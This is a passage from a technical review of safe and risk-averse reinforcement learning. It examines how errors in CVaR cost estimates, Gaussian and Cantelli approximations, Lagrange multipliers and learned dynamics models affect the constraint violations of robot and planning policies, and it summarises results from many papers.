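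Yu and colleagues instead adjust the whole policy to lower the CVaR of total cost from the starting state. They prove that their algorithm reaches a stationary point, where small changes to the policy no longer help, even if the estimated cost distributions are inexact. In a simulated cliff-walking task, it needed far fewer samples than a method that works directly from sampled episodes. Their categorical critic stores a probability for each value on a fixed list of costs. It can record a 1% chance of a crash as 0.01, so the danger in the 50-step example would not disappear. However, the designer has to choose the range of costs in advance.

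### More quantiles

More quantiles represent the tail better. For exponential costs with mean 10, estimating CVaR from one exact quantile in the tail gives a value 3.1 too low, while averaging ten gives a value 0.3 too low. But with more quantiles, the highest one lies further into the tail, where estimates are noisier, so adding quantiles might make the estimated distribution less accurate overall.

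Cheng, Peng and Zhang (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, study this noise in critics that store a separate estimate for every state. They use n sampled steps for each state and action to build an estimated model of the environment, then compute the quantiles that satisfy its Bellman equation. They prove that the largest error in any quantile is at most proportional to √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where m is the number of quantiles. Going from 25 quantiles to 400 with the same n would therefore quadruple the bound.

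*Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) shows that the dependence on m comes from how the error is measured. The paper uses the Wasserstein distance W_p, which raises each quantile's absolute error to the power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. W₁ is the average absolute error, W₂ is the root-mean-square error and W_∞ is the largest error. The paper's bounds grow as follows:

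| Density of rewards | Error measure | Growth of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Stays above a positive minimum | Any W_p, including W_∞ | 1/√n |
| Falls to zero at the ends of the range | W₁, W₂ and any p between them | 1/√n |
| Falls to zero at the ends of the range | W₄ | m^(1/4)/√n |
| Falls to zero at the ends of the range | W_∞ | √m/√n |

For any p above 2, the factor is m^(1/2 − 1/p). Cheng and Zhang construct a two-state example in which even the best possible estimator's error grows at this rate for some increasingly large values of m, up to logarithmic factors, so no algorithm can remove the dependence on m in general. They also prove bounds for p above 2 that don't depend on m, but these shrink more slowly as n increases.

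Adding quantiles does not worsen the bound on sampling error for CVaR at a fixed α. The bound given earlier, δ/√α, uses the root-mean-square error W₂ as δ, and W₂ does not grow with the number of quantiles m. The bound grows only if α shrinks as quantiles are added. If α = 1/m, so that CVaR depends on the highest quantile alone, the bound becomes δ√m and grows at the same rate as the one for W_∞.

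Both papers assume that rewards vary continuously, which excludes the 0-or-1 costs common in robot benchmarks, and neither covers neural networks. Their bounds compare the estimate with the best m-quantile solution, not with the true distribution. Cheng and colleagues bound the difference between those two by 1/(1 − γ) times the largest gap between true quantiles whose levels differ by at most 1/(2m). If a rare disaster costs 100 more than any other outcome, this gap is at least 100 no matter how many quantiles the critic has.

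### Variance reduction

Kuang and colleagues reduce noise by giving tail quantiles less influence on the estimated mean. They fit a curve to all the quantiles that expresses each one in terms of the distribution's mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis. The fit gives less weight to quantile levels below 0.1 and above 0.9. For a simpler version of the curve, they prove that the estimated mean has lower variance than a plain average of the quantiles if the quantile errors are independent and normal and the weights match the errors' true variances. In practice, they tune the weights.

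In a small grid world, the fitted mean converged to the correct value on average over ten runs, while the plain average was slightly off. The method also learned faster than a plain average in most of the simulated robot tasks and Atari games tested. These tests measured the mean, where reducing the tail's influence helps. A designer could estimate tail costs from the fitted curve, but those estimates would depend mainly on ordinary outcomes and, like extrapolation, would miss disasters with a separate cause.

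### Truncated quantiles

Truncated quantile critics pool the quantiles of several networks, sort them, discard some from one end and use the rest as training targets. The technique began with rewards, where it discards the highest quantiles because critics tend to overestimate the reward of the actions a policy selects. COX-Q, the driving and navigation algorithm by Li and colleagues, does the same for rewards. For costs, the policy selects actions with low estimates, which biases those estimates downward, so COX-Q discards the lowest quantiles and keeps the high-cost tail.

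The tail estimate depends heavily on which end of the distribution a critic discards targets from. Suppose costs are exponential with mean 10, and the critic discards a fifth of its targets in one update.

| Discarded targets | Mean | CVaR at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 16.9 |
| Lowest 20% | 12.2 | 19.2 |
| Highest 20% | 5.98 | 9.6 |

Discarding the highest costs would push the estimated CVaR below the true mean. Discarding the lowest 20% raises it, because the CVaR over the worst half is then computed from the worst 40% of the original targets. The critic discards targets at every update, so the increase builds up from state to state, much as it does with nested CVaR. This adds a safety margin but doesn't reduce the noise in the tail quantiles.

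Li and colleagues discarded cost quantiles only in the tasks where robots must stay below a speed limit. They removed five, which is 20% if taken from each critic's 25 quantiles and 4% if taken from the pool of 125. Test costs in these tasks quickly fell to almost zero, but the experiments did not separate the effect of discarding quantiles from that of pooling them. In the navigation tasks, where costs are rare, they kept all the quantiles because discarding too many can hinder learning. The pooled critics' average error in estimated cost still approached zero during training, while other methods remained too cautious or unstable.

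Pooling therefore has better support than truncation. However, all the critics learn from the same pooled targets, and Li and colleagues warn that this may suppress the critics' disagreement on unfamiliar states. COX-Q uses that disagreement to guide exploration. The CVaR that Li and colleagues use also averages about the worst half of the quantiles, so the results provide little evidence about noise further into the tail.

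## Policies at the limit of a CVaR cost constraint

A policy trained under a cost limit tends to end up right at the limit. Suppose a delivery robot earns a return equal to its speed v, and the CVaR of its cost is v². With a limit of d = 25, the best speed is 5, because driving slower gives up return for safety that the limit does not require. Optimization theory calls the general rule complementary slackness. At the best policy,

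λ · (CVaR − d) = 0

so either the CVaR equals the limit or the Lagrange multiplier λ is zero. The multiplier is zero when the limit costs nothing, for example if the robot's top speed is 4 and its CVaR cannot exceed 16. When safety does cost reward, λ is positive and gives the price. Here it is 0.1, so a limit one unit higher would add about 0.1 to the return.

Training brings the estimated CVaR, rather than the true CVaR, to the limit. If the limit is 25 and the estimate is 5 too low, the robot drives at about 5.5 and its true CVaR is 30. If the estimate is 5 too high, it drives at about 4.5 and its true CVaR is 20. With symmetric errors and no safety margin, the true CVaR exceeds the limit about half the time. A more accurate critic reduces the size of the excess but not how often it occurs. The optimizer's curse makes it occur more than half the time, because policies with underestimated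 risk seem to offer more return within the limit, so training tends to select them.

### Errors in the multiplier

Adding the same error to every reward estimate doesn't change which action looks best. But if the cost limit is 25 and a critic underestimates every cost by 3, the policy settles at a true cost of 28. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) make this comparison in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and warn that even a slight error in estimated cost can produce a completely wrong Lagrange multiplier λ.

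Suppose the true CVaR is 27 and the estimate is 24. The multiplier λ then falls when it should rise, and the next policy update gives cost less weight. One such mistake does little damage because λ changes in small steps, but a persistent error does more because λ keeps falling until the estimated CVaR reaches the limit.

Random errors also matter more for CVaR than for the mean, because the CVaR estimate usually has a larger standard error. If the true CVaR is 30 and the estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard error of 10, λ moves the wrong way in 31% of updates. With a standard error of 2.5, it does so in about 2%.

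### Underestimated costs

The errors are often asymmetric. Whenever λ is positive, the policy moves toward actions with low estimated costs, so the optimizer's curse biases those estimates downward. Temporal-difference learning then spreads the underestimate to earlier states.

Wu and colleagues measured this bias in soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier, which learns partly from episodes generated by earlier policies. During training on two simulated robot tasks, they compared the critic's cost estimates with the actual discounted cost averaged over 100 episodes. The critic severely underestimated cost, and the policies often exceeded the limit.

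*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* reports the same bias in two other algorithms, measured against averages over 1,000 episodes. One was constrained policy optimization (CPO), which trains on new episodes from the current policy, so old data cannot fully explain the bias. Neither study separates the effect of minimizing a noisy estimate from the effect of having few costly examples, which can also make estimates too low.

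The second study's remedy, MICE, adds a cost near unsafe states stored in memory, and its estimates were much closer to the true costs. When the researchers instead added a fixed 3, 5 or 15 to the cost estimate, returns fell, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3. So a larger correction is not always safer, and where it applies seems to matter.

Both studies limited mean cost, so they provide only indirect evidence about CVaR limits. Whether the designer limits mean cost or CVaR, policies tend to settle at the limit, and a persistent error affects λ in the same way. Minimizing an estimated CVaR should also bias the estimate downward, more so the noisier it is. But noise can raise the estimate by moving ordinary outcomes into the tail, so the net bias could be upward or downward. Measuring it would take far more episodes than for mean cost, since few episodes fall in the tail.

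### The Gaussian estimate of CVaR

WCSAC, an early algorithm with a CVaR limit, has a version that avoids estimating the tail directly. Its critic predicts the mean and variance of future cost, and the algorithm calculates CVaR as if costs were normally distributed:

CVaR ≈ mean + (φ(z)/α) · standard deviation

Here z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α, and φ(z) is its density at that point. The weight on the standard deviation is about 1.8 at α = 0.1 and 2.7 at α = 0.01.

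The formula can fail badly even if the critic is perfect. Suppose an episode has a cost of 500 with probability 0.01 and zero otherwise. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 49.7, so at α = 0.01 the formula gives 5 + 2.67 × 49.7, or about 138. The true CVaR is 500. Under a limit of 150, the policy appears safe, although its CVaR is more than three times the limit. More data would not help, because the formula assumes the wrong shape for the distribution. The error is larger for rarer disasters. If the disaster's probability and α are both 0.001, the formula gives only 11% of the true CVaR.

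Under the Gaussian estimate, this policy still violates any CVaR limit below 138, whereas it violates a limit on the mean only if that limit is below 5.

Estimating the variance introduces further errors. Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, trained an earlier Gaussian critic with Bellman updates for the mean and the variance. The variance target subtracts the square of the estimated mean. If the true mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 10, overestimating the mean by just 0.5 lowers the variance target from 100 to about zero. Their printed CVaR formula also omits the conversion of α to a z-score, so its weight on the standard deviation never exceeds 0.8, the correct weight for α = 0.5. Even so, policies trained for a smaller α had fewer collisions and took longer to finish in their simulated driving tasks.

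*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) shows how far cost distributions can depart from normal. In two simulated robot tasks, the cost limit was typically five or six standard deviations above the trained policies' mean cost. If costs had been normally distributed with the same mean and variance, roughly one episode in ten million would have exceeded the limit on one task and one in a billion on the other. The actual rates were about 1.1% and 0.2%.

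Tetteh and Fleming tested a Gaussian WCSAC at α = 0.1 on four locomotion tasks, where a simulated robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step on which it moves too fast. With a cost limit of 25, all three training runs met the limit on HalfCheetah and Ant, but the average return on Ant was −683, compared with 2,656 for the researchers' own controller. The average CVaR exceeded the limit on Walker2d, at 34, and on Hopper, at 180. These failures don't necessarily come from the Gaussian assumption, because Tetteh and Fleming fixed λ at 5 for WCSAC instead of adjusting it to the limit, and used values of 20 to 30 for their own controller.

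According to *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (Kim and Oh, 2022), WCSAC can also become too cautious when many violations early in training drive λ up. Kim and Oh instead restrict how far each update can change the policy. They derive an upper bound on the new policy's CVaR, but the practical algorithm drops the part that allows for approximation error, because it would make the updates too small. The bound also assumes normally distributed costs.

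### Navigation among hazards

Tetteh and Fleming measured the tail costs of five standard algorithms that limit mean cost. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes on navigation tasks with many hazards, again with a limit of 25. Each row of the table is an average over one to four training runs.

| Task | Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | CVaR at α = 0.1 | CVaR divided by limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
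| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
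| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

Tail costs were 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit, but most of these policies also exceeded the limit on the mean. Only CPO on PointGoal1 met the mean limit but not the tail limit. In BCPPO's experiments, 18 of 175 runs did the same.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried to bring the tail within the limit with four kinds of stricter constraint, in 38 training runs on PointGoal1 and PointButton1:

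- In 13 runs, a critic predicted the worst violation ahead, and training used its predictions to decide where to pursue return and where to reduce risk.
- In four runs, the robot could observe how much of its cost budget remained, and a penalty replaced the reward once it had overspent.
- In 12 runs, λ responded to the tail of recent episode costs instead of their mean.
- In nine runs, λ responded to recent tail costs and a distributional critic with 32 quantiles also supplied a CVaR penalty for each state and action.

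None of the approaches worked. As the penalties grew stronger, return fell toward zero while CVaR on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130. On PointButton1, where the researchers tried only the last two approaches, CVaR stayed between 200 and 420.

Tetteh and Fleming say that their results do not isolate the cause of these failures, so critic error is only one possible explanation. They suggest that the robot may need to cross hazards to do its task. The remaining-budget method also failed, although it counts costs as they occur and does not need a cost critic. A robot that stops trying to reach the goal can still have a high cost if it stays inside a hazard. This may explain the combination of low returns and high CVaRs, since the highest-cost navigation episodes accumulated violations over long stretches.

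Some of the tail estimates were also very noisy. In the runs where λ responded to the tail of recent costs, each estimate used only the ten latest episodes. At α = 0.1, the CVaR of ten episodes is the cost of the worst one. Each configuration was trained only once.

A critic's CVaR for one state and action also differs from the CVaR of complete episodes, and discounting can make the gap very large. Suppose a robot drives safely for 700 steps and then incurs a cost of 1 on each of the remaining 300, for a total of 300. With a discount factor of 0.99, a perfect critic at the first step predicts a discounted cost of about 0.08. A designer who compares that prediction directly with a limit of 25 will think the policy is safe.

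Tetteh and Fleming also varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one training run per setting. The return was near 27 with both one hazard and eight, but CVaR rose from 41 to 177. With 16 hazards, the return fell to 6.8 and CVaR rose to 397. The run with two hazards did not fit this pattern. Its return was −0.4, and its CVaR was 116 even though 94% of its episodes stayed within the limit.

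### Success in locomotion

The locomotion results were much better. The researchers' controller, OQ-SAC, applies a CVaR penalty at α = 0.25 and explores actions whose cost is uncertain. The table compares it with two algorithms that limit mean cost.

| Task | OQ-SAC return | OQ-SAC CVaR | SAC-Lagrangian return | SAC-Lagrangian CVaR | PPO-Lagrangian return | PPO-Lagrangian CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
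| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 | 3,146 | 581 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 | 517 | 18 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 | 171 | 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 | 551 | 54 |

OQ-SAC kept CVaR at α = 0.1 within the limit in every run on three tasks and in four of five runs on Walker2d. On the navigation tasks it exceeded the limit, as the other methods did, and its CVaRs were between 204 and 468.

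The CVaR penalty does not explain the success. With a penalty on mean cost instead, every run on HalfCheetah and Hopper still met the tail limit. Average returns were 2,948 on HalfCheetah and 1,246 on Hopper, at least as high as with the CVaR penalty. Removing the special exploration while keeping the CVaR penalty also worked, but no experiment removed both.

A likely reason is that these robots can avoid almost all cost by staying below the speed threshold. If the mean cost is 0.1, CVaR at α = 0.1 cannot exceed 1, whichever measure the penalty uses. OQ-SAC's policies were therefore usually far below the limit, where a moderate critic error cannot cause a violation. The researchers chose a fixed λ for each task instead of letting it adjust until cost reached 25, partly because an adjusting λ had been unstable in a trial on Ant, where the final return was −628.

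Tetteh and Fleming propose that a policy can control its tail when it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and high in return. Almost all of OQ-SAC's episodes on HalfCheetah and Walker2d were safe and high in return, compared with few or none on the navigation tasks they examined. They present this as an association. The successes were all on locomotion tasks and the failures to find a safe policy were all on navigation tasks, so other differences between the two kinds of task could explain the pattern.

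### Safety margins

The simplest protection against errors at the limit is to train with a lower limit. If the error in estimated CVaR is normally distributed with a standard error of 5, lowering the limit by 8.2 reduces the chance of exceeding the true limit from 50% to 5%. The robot with a CVaR of v² would then train with a limit of 16.8 instead of 25 and drive at 4.1 instead of 5, which reduces its return by 18%. With a standard error of 10, the same protection reduces return by 41%, and above about 15 the required margin exceeds the limit itself. The margin must be larger if the critic underestimates costs on average.

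A lower limit on mean cost can also control the tail. Tetteh and Fleming trained SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian with mean limits of 25, 10 and 5, then checked whether CVaR was at most 25. On HalfCheetah, SAC-Lagrangian met this CVaR limit with a mean limit of 10, but its return was 1,693, well below OQ-SAC's 2,868. PPO-Lagrangian's CVaR exceeded 25 there at every mean limit tested. On Hopper, both algorithms met the CVaR limit with a mean limit of 5, and their returns of 1,000 and 1,319 were higher than OQ-SAC's. These results come from one run per setting.

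Wu and colleagues make the margin depend on uncertainty. Their algorithm, CAL, trains several cost critics and estimates the cost as their average plus k times their standard deviation. If the critics average 22 with a standard deviation of 2 and k is 2, the algorithm treats the cost as 26, which is over a limit of 25. Larger values of k generally reduced cost, but overly large ones also reduced reward. On two of the tasks, CAL with k = 0 never found a policy within the limit.

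As with other ensembles, a mistake that all the critics share does not widen the margin. On PointButton2, even the raised estimates were not too high early in training, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the rarity of costs in that task. An uncertainty margin may therefore protect least before the critics have seen many accidents.

CAL also replaces λ in the policy update with

max(0, λ + c · (estimated cost − d))

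where c is a positive constant. With λ = 1 and c = 0.5, an estimate of 27 raises the weight on cost to 2 immediately, and an estimate of 24 lowers it to 0.5. This reduced oscillation around the limit, and with it the number of violations. It responds to the estimate, however, so a persistent underestimate still weakens the penalty.

In a test on a real advertising platform, the constraint was a minimum return on investment for each advertiser, and the policy could change only once a week. In the last two of the four weeks, CAL had the highest payments and the lowest violation rate of five methods, but it violated the constraint for 17–18% of advertisers.

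Longer training on a fixed dataset cannot remove critic error either. In *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) present an algorithm that balances reward and cost within a band around the cost limit. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove a bound on how far expected cost can exceed the limit. More training shrinks one part of this bound, but the part due to critic error remains.

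### Cantelli limits

A designer who distrusts the Gaussian formula can instead assume the worst distribution with the same mean and variance. Cantelli's inequality gives the highest possible probability that cost exceeds its mean by x or more:

P(C − mean ≥ x) ≤ variance / (variance + x²)

Setting x to the distance between the mean and the limit, and requiring the right-hand side to be at most α, gives:

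mean + standard deviation × √((1 − α)/α) ≤ d

The left-hand side is the worst-case CVaR that Yoo and Woo use. The table shows the results of both formulas for the policy with a 1% chance of a cost of 500.

| α | True CVaR | Gaussian estimate | Cantelli bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 92 | 154 |
| 0.01 | 500 | 138 | 500 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 172 | 1,577 |

The Cantelli bound never falls below the true CVaR if the mean and variance are correct. At α = 0.01 it is exact, because a single disaster whose probability equals α is the worst case for its mean and variance. At other values of α it can be several times too high and rule out safe policies.

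Tangri and Calliess built this bound into a version of CPO called Canary. A critic normally learns from the costs of individual steps, but the variance depends on the square of the total cost. If the cost so far is y, a further cost of c raises that square by 2yc + c². Canary therefore adds y to the robot's state and trains a critic on these increases as if they were ordinary costs.

The table compares Canary with a method that limits CVaR at α = 0.02 using a distributional critic, and with an algorithm that does not limit cost. Each method was trained 30 times on three tasks, with the requirement that at most 2% of episodes exceed the cost limit.

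| Task | Runs meeting the 2% requirement, Canary | Runs meeting it, CVaR limit | Reward, Canary | Reward, CVaR limit | Reward, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 100% | 0% | 81 | 123 | 1,321 |
| PointGoal | 87% | 87% | 4.0 | 6.4 | 69.0 |
| IcyLake | 87% | 53% | 0.67 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

If CVaR at α = 0.02 is within the limit, no more than 2% of episodes can exceed the limit. The CVaR method failed in every EcoAnt run and almost half the IcyLake runs, so its policies' true CVaR must have exceeded the limit at least part of the time in those runs. One would expect this from estimation errors at the limit, though incomplete optimization could also contribute.

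Canary was at least as reliable on every task, but its reward was 28–38% lower than the CVaR method's. On EcoAnt, some of that difference may reflect the CVaR method's violations. Canary also did not fully enforce its own constraint, since every run on EcoAnt and PointGoal ended with the Cantelli bound above the limit. Runs that met the 2% requirement did so only because Cantelli's inequality is loose. These results therefore do not guarantee that CVaR was within the limit.

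When α is small and most episodes have some cost, the Cantelli bound is easier to estimate than CVaR. Tangri and Calliess prove, under several assumptions, that the relative variance of an estimated CVaR constraint grows in proportion to 1/α as α shrinks. For the Cantelli constraint, it is proportional to 1/f, where f is the share of episodes with any cost. It therefore stays stable if f is large, because every episode helps to estimate the mean and variance.

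The advantage disappears when disasters are rare and there are no everyday costs. If a sample contains no disaster, the Cantelli bound is zero, so the policy passes the check for any positive limit.

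## Risk-averse planning with a learned dynamics model

A robot with a learned dynamics model can look for disasters in simulation before it acts, instead of waiting for one to appear in its recorded episodes. However, the simulations are only as accurate as the model, and a search for the best plan tends to choose plans that the model wrongly predicts will go well.

### How a planner uses the model

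Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, introduced an influential planner called PETS. At each moment it does the following:

1. It proposes many sequences of future actions.
2. It simulates each sequence several times from the current state. At each simulated step, a network predicts a distribution over next states, and a random draw from it becomes the next state.
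3. It scores each sequence by its average total reward over the simulations.
4. It proposes new sequences similar to the best ones and scores those too.
5. It carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again.

PETS uses five networks and runs 20 simulations of each action sequence. The spread that each network predicts represents randomness in the environment, while differences between the networks represent uncertainty from limited data. After each trial, PETS retrains the networks on all the data collected so far.

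On four simulated control tasks, PETS matched the final performance of PPO, a standard algorithm without a dynamics model, in fewer than 100 trials. It needed 125 times less data than PPO on one of these tasks, HalfCheetah. Ensembles of networks that predict a distribution over next states did best on three of the four tasks, and a single network that predicts only one next state did worst. PETS scores action sequences by their mean reward, so it is not risk-averse.

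### Model exploitation

Suppose a robot's data include thousands of trips around a table but no collisions with it. The model may then wrongly predict that the robot can drive through a corner of the table. If 1% of proposed action sequences cut through the corner, the chance that the planner considers at least one of them is about 10% with ten proposals and 99% with 500. The planner will then pick such a sequence because it is the shortest and so scores best, even if the model is right about the other 99% of sequences.

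Researchers call this problem model exploitation. In *RENEW*'s (2026) description, a policy finds transitions that the model misestimates and gets high returns in the model but not in the real environment. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) compares plans that exploit the model to inputs designed to fool an image classifier. It cites a case from Boney and colleagues in which true return fell over successive rounds of planning while predicted return stayed high.

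*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a value inversion, in which the model ranks options in the wrong order.

Overoptimistic predictions alone are weak evidence that a planner is exploiting model errors, since the optimism may raise every plan's score equally. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), every planner's predicted return exceeded its actual return, by about 2.1 with 10-step plans and about 2.5 with 30-step plans. The paper found no evidence that its main gradient-based planner was more optimistic than planners that sample actions at random. Such a difference might be expected if harder searches found more errors. The paper attributes the shared optimism to a value function fitted to better-than-average outcomes.

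*Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task where a two-link arm swings upright. The paper suggests that short simulations and replanning at every step probably helped. Planners tend to exploit model errors, but how much damage this does varies between tasks.

### Errors that grow with each simulated step

Each simulated step starts from the previous prediction, so errors carry forward. Suppose each step adds an error of 1 mm to the robot's predicted position and increases the existing error by 10%. The total error is 16 mm after 10 steps, 16 cm after 30 and 1.2 m after 50. The simulation may also drift into states unlike any in the data, where each new error is larger.

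Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, bound the effect on expected return. Let ε be the largest difference between the true and predicted probability of any event at the next step. With rewards between −R and R and a discount factor of γ, this error changes the expected return by at most

2γRε / (1 − γ)²

With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 198. Returns range from −100 to 100, so an error of one percentage point per step makes the guarantee almost useless. Actual errors are usually much smaller than this worst case.

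Shorter simulations accumulate less error from the dynamics model, but a 10-step simulation cannot include a fall down a staircase 15 steps away. A critic can estimate the cost beyond the last simulated step, but this reintroduces the errors of learned critics.

### CVaR over an ensemble

A risk-averse planner replaces the average in step 3 with CVaR over the pooled simulations, much as RACER pools its critics' predictions. In the table example, suppose the planner runs four simulations with each of five models. One model always predicts a collision costing 100, and the others always predict a passage with no cost. The mean cost of cutting the corner is 20, but its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100, because the worst two of the 20 simulations end in a collision. If a detour costs 30, a planner that uses the mean cuts the corner, while one that uses CVaR takes the detour.

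CVaR also prevents one overoptimistic model from making a plan look attractive. If one model predicts a huge reward and the other four predict none, the mean rises, but CVaR at α = 0.1 does not.

The protection depends on at least one model predicting the collision. If all five predict no collision, cutting the corner has a CVaR of 0 and the planner drives into the table. CVaR can also make the planner avoid a harmless route if the one model that predicts a collision is wrong.

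### Twenty simulations per plan

Even with a perfect model, 20 simulations may not include a rare disaster. Suppose a sequence has a 1% chance of a disaster with a cost of 1,000 and otherwise has zero cost. Its true CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100, and the planner estimates this by averaging the two highest costs from the 20 simulations.

| Disasters in 20 simulations | Probability | Estimated CVaR |
|---|---|---|
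| None | 0.82 | 0 |
| One | 0.17 | 500 |
| Two or more | 0.02 | 1,000 |

The average estimate, 99.5, is nearly right, but the optimizer's curse applies when a planner picks the sequence with the lowest estimate. About 82 of 100 sequences with this risk will show no disaster.

The planner needs 299 simulations of a sequence to have a 95% chance of seeing the disaster at least once, or about 150,000 simulations per round of planning for 500 sequences. Replanning helps a little because it draws new simulations at each step, but the planner can switch to another dangerous sequence whose latest simulations happen to show no disaster.

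*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) uses 200 particles, each representing a possible current state. Even 200 independent samples would have a 13% chance of missing a disaster that occurs with 1% probability. On a pushing task, applying CVaR to the immediate cost reduced collisions with obstacles by roughly 40%, but the robot reached its goal less often.

A planner can avoid this sampling error if its model outputs probabilities directly. In *Learning Smooth State-Dependent Traversability from Dense Point Clouds* (2025), a network predicts a distribution of terrain risk, and the planner calculates CVaR from it. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) trains a motion planner on scenes with two possible developments, each with a probability from a learned model. If the worse one has a probability p below α, CVaR gives it a weight of p/α. At α = 0.1, a worse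 development with a probability of 1% therefore always gets a weight of 0.1, whereas 20 simulations would usually miss it. But the weight is only as accurate as the predicted probability, and a disaster that the model leaves out gets no weight.

### Uncertainty penalties and staying close to the data

Two algorithms from 2020 address exploitation in offline training by making the model pessimistic. Both train a policy in simulation instead of replanning at each step.

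MOPO, by Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward at each simulated step:

penalized reward = predicted reward − w · u(s, a)

Here w is a weight the designer chooses, and u(s, a) should be at least as large as the model's error for action a in state s. If u meets this condition and w is large enough, the policy's penalized return in the model never exceeds its true return.

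In practice, MOPO sets u to the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. It also does not directly measure disagreement between the networks. If one network confidently predicts that the robot will stop and another that it will crash, both standard deviations are small, and so is the penalty. Chua and colleagues warn that the variance such a network predicts can be arbitrary when the input is far from its training data.

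MOReL instead labels each state-action pair as known or unknown. An unknown pair sends the simulation to a permanent halt state with a large penalty. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the algorithm ends a simulation when the ensemble disagrees strongly. Kidambi and colleagues report that MOReL achieved the best result on 12 of 20 benchmark settings, compared with 5 for the best earlier algorithm.

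MOPO's policy can cross a short unfamiliar stretch to reach a better route, but an overestimated reward there can also outweigh the uncertainty penalty and mislead the policy. MOReL prevents this error when its detector recognizes the unfamiliar states, but it also rules out useful shortcuts through them.

A third approach keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the data. The table compares MOPO with two such methods, BEAR and BRAC-v, and with MBPO, which trains in simulation without a penalty. The first two rows give raw returns, and the others give scores where 100 is expert performance.

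| Task | MBPO | MOPO | BEAR | BRAC-v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, jumping | 2,971 | 4,017 | 17 | 871 |
| Ant, running at an angle | 14 | 2,531 | 1,658 | 2,333 |
| Hopper, varied data | 49.8 | 67.5 | 10.8 | 0.9 |
| Hopper, data from one policy | 4.9 | 28.0 | 47.6 | 32.3 |
| Walker2d, data from one policy | 12.7 | 17.8 | 33.2 | 81.3 |

The data for the jumping task came from robots rewarded for running, so staying close to the data kept the policy from learning to jump well. MOPO did better on this task, but worse where all the data came from one partly trained policy. Yu and colleagues suggest that such data vary too little to train a good dynamics model. A penalty can also lower scores. On Hopper data that combined expert and weaker behaviour, MOPO scored 23.7 and MBPO 56.0, while imitating the data scored 111.9. All these figures are averages, so they do not show how bad the worst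 episodes were.

The robot planner in *Back on Track* (2026) stays close to the data by searching near previously collected actions, which the paper says reduces exploitation but does not eliminate it.

### One risk measure for chance and model error

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, argue that risk aversion can replace these separate safeguards. A robot should avoid a fall whether the cause would be a gust of wind or a mistake in its model, so one risk measure can cover both. Earlier risk-averse offline algorithms combined a distributional critic with a separate method for staying close to the data. The proposed algorithm, 1R2R, needs neither:

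1. It starts from a state in the dataset, and the current policy chooses an action.
2. It draws ten possible next states from an ensemble of five models.
3. It continues from a random one of the worst, as judged by the critic. At α = 0.5, it chooses among the worst five.
4. After one or five such steps, it adds the simulated experience to the training data. The policy and critic then train on half real and half simulated data.

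For normally distributed predictions, Rigter and colleagues show that the reduction in value is proportional to

√(σ_A² + σ_E²)

where σ_A is the standard deviation from chance and σ_E is the standard deviation of the models' average predictions. With no chance variation, a disagreement of 4 produces a combined value of 4. With a chance variation of 10, the same disagreement raises the combined value only from 10 to 10.8. Merging the two therefore gives little extra protection against model error in places that are already very random.

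1R2R uses nested CVaR, so Rigter and colleagues choose mild values of α, between 0.5 and 0.9. At α = 0.9, a next state with a true probability of 1% appears in about 1.1% of simulated steps, and at α = 0.5 in about 2%. Ten worst outcomes in a row multiply a path's weight by up to 2.9 at α = 0.9 and up to 1,024 at α = 0.5.

The table shows each finished policy's average return over the worst 10% of episodes, so higher is better. The TD3+BC method keeps the policy close to the data. The Hopper and Walker2d robots had to withstand strong random forces.

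| Task | 1R2R | 1R2R without risk aversion | MOPO | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 64.0 | 31.4 | 55.0 | 27.0 |
| HIV treatment | 53.9 | 41.2 | 0.0 | 35.8 |
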